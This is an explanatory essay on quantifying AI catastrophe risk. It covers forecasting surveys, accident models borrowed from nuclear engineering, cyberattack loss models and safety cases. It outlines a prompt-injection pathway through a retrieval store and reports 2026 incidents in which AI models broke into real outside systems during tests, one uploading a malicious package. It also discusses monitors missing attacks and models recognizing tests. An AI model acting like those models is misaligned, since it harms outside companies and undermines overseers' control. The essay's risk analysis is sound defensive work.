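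The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction from AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore be an unusual group, and their 3% estimate is weaker evidence of what experts in general believe than it appears.

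Experts who have read the same things tend to make the same mistakes. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. The design effect, which corrects for near-copies of a test prompt, can also correct for correlated errors among experts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, 89 experts provide about as much information as nine independent ones. If it is 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and adding another thousand experts would make almost no difference.

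The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the institute asked the public for the chance of human extinction in two ways. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still explain the whole gap between 3% and 0.38%.

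AI researchers also give inconsistent probabilities. In the AI Impacts survey, those who answered a question about disaster from any advance in AI, with no time limit, gave a median of 5%. Those who answered a question about disaster from humanity's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second kind of disaster is included in the first, so it can't be more likely.

The complaint about LEAP itself concerned a question that asked the panel what percentage of its own members would think, in 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism, and *Introducing LEAP* now has the corrected version.

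### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to learn to manage AI, want governments to ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. She can use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a theory that predicts extinction by AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement, in which case the number is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should have a better reason than a guess for restricting what people may do.

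They add that a good track record wouldn't help, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that he never gives any event a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it takes around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

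Those numbers are so large because hardly any of the imagined events are rare. Suppose the rival instead gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that are all extremely unlikely, and none of them happens. By the rule of three, that is enough to reject his 1% estimate at 95% confidence. So researchers can test whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that researchers can't find 300 independent events that resemble extinction by AI.

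Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants experts to give more numbers instead of none. For example, a die might have one side with a star, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The difference between the two is your ignorance. A single probability of 1/3, based on the three sides you have seen, doesn't show this difference.

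Lohn applies this to the 25% risk of extinction that one group of worried experts gave. They might mean that a quarter of conclusive evidence points to extinction and three quarters points against it. Or they might mean 0.1% evidence for extinction, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The ratio is the same, but a minister should respond differently, perhaps by paying for research in the second case. Asking experts for all three numbers takes little effort and would probably show that some of their disagreement is about how to report ignorance. A minister still wouldn't know what to do if the ignorance remained after the research budget was spent.

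Defenders of forecasting reply that a government's decisions imply probabilities even if it never writes them down. For example, a restriction on AI might cost $500 billion a year and halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. If the government values that loss at $1,000 trillion, or $1.25 million per death, the restriction is worth its cost when the yearly risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the restriction as too expensive is acting as though the risk is below 0.1%.

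The tournament's forecasts fall on both sides of that line. If the danger is spread evenly over the years, the AI experts' 12% by 2100 is about 0.16% a year, so the restriction is worthwhile. The superforecasters' 2.1% is about 0.03% a year, so it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this kind of decision, in which a drastic policy depends on whose guesses one prefers. But a decision not to restrict AI depends on that preference just as much. A reader made much the same point in a comment on their essay, arguing that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would probably make the risk worse, as they claim.

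A restriction with the same effect at a tenth of the cost would be worthwhile under either forecast, because the break-even risk would then be 0.01% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The case for such policies depends much less on whose estimate is right.

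## Building an accident model for AI

An expert who gives a single probability of extinction by AI has to estimate the whole path at once, from today's systems to extinction. A few research groups instead break the path into steps, as NUREG-1150 did for reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop, found only a small number of publications to build on. Cyberattacks are among the most developed subjects in AI risk modeling, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

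### A list of hazards and two scales

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt. Its method is a workbook that an assessor fills in for a particular AI system. The workbook starts from a list of hazards under four main headings: what the system can do, what it knows about, what it has access to, and which parts of the world it could harm. The assessor takes one ability at a time, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and holds everything else fixed. She has to consider harm from the system succeeding at something people don't want and from it failing at something they do want.

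The assessor then writes out a pathway for each serious hazard. In one example, an AI system copies outside documents into a store that it consults when answering questions. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. A later question makes the system retrieve those instructions, and it sends private data to someone who shouldn't have it. She can trace the pathway forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

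She estimates the pathway's probability by multiplying the chance that the system has the necessary ability, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Each chance is conditional on the steps before it. Test results can help her estimate some of these chances. For example, if a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence about the filter.

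Wisakanto and colleagues ask for bands instead of exact figures. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, or at comparable financial losses. The death toll of the Minab strike and the cost of the Binance theft both fall in the second level, labelled "tragic".

A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, which loses a lot of information. A 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths both get a 7, although the expected number of deaths is 70 in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

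Reactor analysts add up the probabilities of their pathways, but the workbook reports the highest level that any pathway reaches. Suppose an assessor finds ten independent pathways to a disaster with 500 million deaths, each with a chance of 1 in 200. The chance of at least one is about 5%, which the table would rate 9, but the workbook shows the 8 that each pathway gets alone. Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest level so that averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. As a result, the workbook can rank dangers but can't estimate the total chance of catastrophe.

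### Nine models of cyberattack

The research organization SaferAI covers much less ground but produces actual numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by states. For each kind, they estimate yearly losses as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

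They first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, using sources such as police reports, security companies' data and past cases. Then they ask experts how AI would change it. The questions refer to two *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test problems: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real security flaws. For example, an expert might estimate how often an attack would succeed if the attackers had an AI that could solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty. When a new model comes out, its benchmark score determines which estimates to use, so they don't have to ask the experts again.

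Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess and a lowest and highest plausible value, and said how confident they were in that range. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set. Each kind of attack required about 50 such estimates per expert, so the nine covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

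With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models but fell for espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues say these losses fell because the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, and because the experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those for a world without AI.

Narrowing a lopsided range can lower its average even when the most likely value stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as

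(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest value is 1, the most likely 10 and the highest 50, the average is 15.2. If the range narrows to between 5 and 15 and the most likely value stays at 10, the average is 10. Expected losses would fall by a third, even though nobody predicted that attackers would do worse.

Both groups answered the questions about ransomware attacks on smaller firms. The human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the other group did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The groups mostly agreed about the chances of success but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. The other eight models may therefore understate AI's effect.

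Human panels have their own problems. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier workshop on the same kind of question, in which two groups of experts gave different answers because each had settled on a different argument during its discussion.

### A ransomware attack from attempt to harm

In the ransomware model, a gang of about ten people gets into a firm through a flaw in an internet-facing website or device. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom, typically around $100,000.

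Murray and colleagues estimated the number of such gangs by starting with about 700 groups that use larger criminals' ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these have the right size and skill, that 40% of those attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by this route. That leaves about ten gangs. More cautious and more generous assumptions gave estimates of 1 and 40.

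An attempt has to succeed at several steps. Suppose a gang gets in 20% of the time, then takes control of more machines 50% of the time, copies the data 50% of the time and encrypts the computers 40% of the time. The chance that all four steps succeed is 2%. The table combines this 2% chance with Murray and colleagues' figures for gangs and attempts in a world without useful AI. The figures for success and damage are illustrative.

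| Factor | Low | Most likely | High | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 | 39% |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | 10% |
| Chance of success | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | 29% |

The most likely values give 2,000 attempts, 40 successes and $20 million in losses a year. If the factors vary independently, the 90% range for yearly losses is about $0.6 million to $240 million. The last column compares the squared logarithms of each factor's high-to-low ratio, because these add up when independent factors are multiplied.

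The largest uncertainty is about the number of gangs, and no test of an AI model can reduce it. But even if the police could count the gangs exactly, the top of the range for losses would still be about 100 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues likewise found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty in their models.

AI's effect on losses may be easier to estimate than the losses themselves. Suppose AI increases the number of gangs by 50%, attempts by 30% and damage by 20%, and doubles the chance of success. Losses then rise to about 4.7 times their original level, whether there were 1 or 40 gangs to begin with. Murray and colleagues recommend using their results for comparisons like this, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

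They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, as if its safeguards didn't work, and they leave out improvements in defence. Their method needs a record of similar attacks to start from, so they say entirely new threats would require a different approach. Extinction by AI is one such threat, and every factor in a model of it would have to come from judgement.

### What reactor engineers could take for granted

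A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, so engineers can spend years on its accident model. AI models change much faster. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, and Murray and colleagues say that questioning experts about one kind of attack takes weeks or months. Tying the experts' estimates to benchmark scores gets around this problem only while the benchmarks measure what attackers need. Neither of the two benchmarks tests skill at deceiving people, though many attacks begin with deception.

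Engineers can also measure how often a diesel generator fails. A neural network has no parts like that, and Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily divide one into components with separate failure rates. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says that even thorough tests can miss faults that lie between the test cases.

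Unlike the network, the safeguards around an AI model have separate parts that a developer can test. The developer can stage 1,000 attempted break-ins and count how many a monitoring program misses, or measure how often staff approve a dangerous request without reading it. An accident model of these safeguards would therefore resemble a reactor's much more closely than an accident model of the network would.

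Rasmussen's list of accidents could be nearly complete because every large release requires melted fuel. No single step is required for all AI disasters, but some kinds do have one. For example, a model can't copy itself out of a company's computers unless its data leaves through a network connection or on a storage device, and engineers can list those. But nobody can list every way AI might contribute to a war. Even for cybercrime, Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of the risk would take many more than their nine risk models.

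Safeguards can fail together, as backup generators can, and nobody knows how often AI safeguards would. For example, two monitors that are versions of the same model might each miss 10% of attacks. If half of the attacks that one misses also get past the other, 5% of attacks get past both, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. Developers can measure the overlap for attacks they think of, but not for attacks that only a more capable model would find.

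Unlike the tsunami that hit Fukushima, human attackers look for weak points. Suppose they have three routes into a system, with success rates of 10%, 9% and 8%. An analyst who assumes that they use all three equally often will predict that closing the easiest one cuts successful attacks by 37%. But attackers who know the rates would already be using only the easiest route. If it closed, they would switch to the next easiest, and their success rate would fall by only a tenth. Something similar happened after police disrupted the ransomware operation LockBit in February 2024. The number of ransomware groups naming victims rose from 43 to 68, according to figures that Murray and colleagues cite.

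An AI system might look for weak points too. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling one to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". This comparison fits the worst case, but it is too strong for a model that its developer has trained and now keeps fixed. Such a model can still behave in ways nobody has seen when its surroundings change.

### How far engineers could trust reactor software

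Nuclear engineers had a milder version of these problems when they began to use software in the systems that shut reactors down. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system at the Sizewell B reactor needed to have no more than a 1 in 10 million chance of failing each time it was needed.

Since regulators accepted a failure probability no lower than 1 in 1,000 for the main system's software, a separate backup would have to supply the remaining factor of 10,000. If the backup also failed in 1% of the cases where the software did, the combined failure probability would be 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too high.

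The EPR reactor proposed for Britain was required to have no more than one failure in a billion demands. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged that the requirement had become 100 times stricter while methods for checking it had not kept up. Cheap computing had made it feasible to simulate far more tests, but the main doubts became whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results caught every failure. AI developers who run a million automated trials face the same two doubts, and the model may also recognize that it is being tested.

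Protection software is simple compared with a language model. Littlewood and Strigini note that such software can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. If experts couldn't agree on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a system designed to be checked, a developer who claims 1 in a million for a large neural network needs very unusual evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest probability of failure anyone can claim for software depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They reject some readers' interpretation that they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They also disagree with engineers who want to give up on probabilities for software. They think a calculation that ends in low confidence is useful, because people learn from it how little they know before they switch the system on.

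### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had accidents that resemble the near misses the NRC collects. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

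Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal test. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

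In Anthropic's cases, two barriers failed: the test's isolation from the internet, and the models' own restraint once they had signs that the systems were real. A third barrier held. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, so investigators could work out what had happened. Another barrier held in OpenAI's case, where the company could still halt its training run.

The NRC would now estimate each event's chance of ending in core damage, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent of core damage for the break-ins. If it means serious losses at another company, some of the break-ins may have come fairly close. If it means an AI that nobody can shut down, an analyst would have to know what else the model needed to do and how likely it was to try, and she has no failure rates for either.

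The expected rate of disasters depends heavily on the missing probability. If there were ten such break-ins a year and each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a disaster, we should expect one disaster every ten years, or one every 100,000 years if the chance were 1 in a million. The public also doesn't know how many tests the companies ran or how many break-ins they missed.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split expected losses into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. The second probability is missing here. They show that, under certain assumptions, it equals the probability that a faulty output takes effect before anyone stops it. Engineers can influence it through measurable factors, such as how quickly staff notice a fault and shut the system down. But estimating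 it for AI will take data from many real incidents, which Srivastava and Sah don't yet have.

AI developers have one advantage over nuclear engineers, who can't rerun Three Mile Island. After a model breaks into an outside system, its developer could build a sealed copy of that system, restart the model from the moment it got in, and count how often it goes further in 1,000 runs. This estimate would be better than a guess, but it would be wrong if the model detected that the system was a copy, and it would leave out how the victim's staff might have responded.

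The break-ins are useful even without probabilities, because they show engineers what to fix. Four companies had similar accidents within a few months, which suggests that they share a weakness in how they isolate tests. An accident model that treated the companies' safeguards as independent would leave out this shared weakness.

### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

Even a finished accident model that put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion would not justify believing that figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

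P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The full risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the case where the argument is flawed, so an even lower figure in the report would barely change the total.

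Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, a flaw in it probably means the risk is higher than estimated, because nearly every other possible value is higher.

They consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw rather optimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff make dose errors in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though patients' lives may depend on the dose.

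Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook contains slips of this kind. To help assessors judge small probabilities, it gives everyday examples for each likelihood band. It puts the chance of rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the real chance is 1 in 46,656, two bands lower. It also swaps the bands for two poker hands, a straight flush and four of a kind.

For AI, the hardest number to choose is the risk if the analysis is flawed. A reasonable choice is the reader's own estimate from before seeing the analysis. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million, and there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw. A reader who began with the 3% median of the forecasting tournament's experts should now estimate about 0.3%. One who began with the superforecasters' 0.38% should now estimate about 0.04%. Both estimates fall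 tenfold but remain far above one in a million, and the two readers still disagree by a factor of eight.

A second argument can lower the estimated risk further if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, there is a 1% chance that both are, and the first reader's estimate falls to about 0.03%. But two arguments about AI may well share an assumption, such as that models behave the same way in tests and in real use. If half of the flaws in one argument also affect the other, the chance that both are flawed is 5%, and her estimate is 0.15%.

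### Safety cases and limits on risk

Some companies now write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases and mandatory reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Writing down the argument in a safety case makes it easier for others to find mistakes. But if the argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a company can make its safety case easier to argue by describing a narrower use than the system will really have.

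The EU's Code of Practice asks for some of the same work. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, its third draft had sections on analysing systemic risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and reporting on each model. They think such rules give companies few practical methods for estimating the risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released to the public, but only sometimes covers models in internal use. The break-in at OpenAI involved an unreleased model, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late.

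Neither the Code's headings nor a safety case specifies how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its thresholds by capability. The company won't release a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", a phrase that could mean almost any level of risk. Murray and colleagues object that measuring only a model's capabilities doesn't show how much a company's safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are adequate.

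Aviation has a numerical limit for critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, but having a limit doesn't guarantee that anyone can check whether a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the aviation guidance on software required a very low failure probability, said that nobody could prove it in practice, and then allowed other evidence that wasn't good enough.

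A numerical limit for AI would have this problem too. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI disaster, and a developer estimates 1 in 50,000, give or take a factor of 20, which is about as uncertain as the ransomware example. The true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in a million, so the regulator can't tell whether the developer has met the limit. To be reasonably sure, she would have to require a best estimate of 1 in 200,000 or lower. The choice of experts could also determine whether the developer passes, since estimates from Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

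She could instead use the accident model to decide which safeguards matter most and limit how often those may fail. For example, she could require a monitor to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 staged break-ins. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 detections in a row. The developer can run that test in a day and repeat it for every new model, as long as someone outside the company keeps inventing new break-ins.
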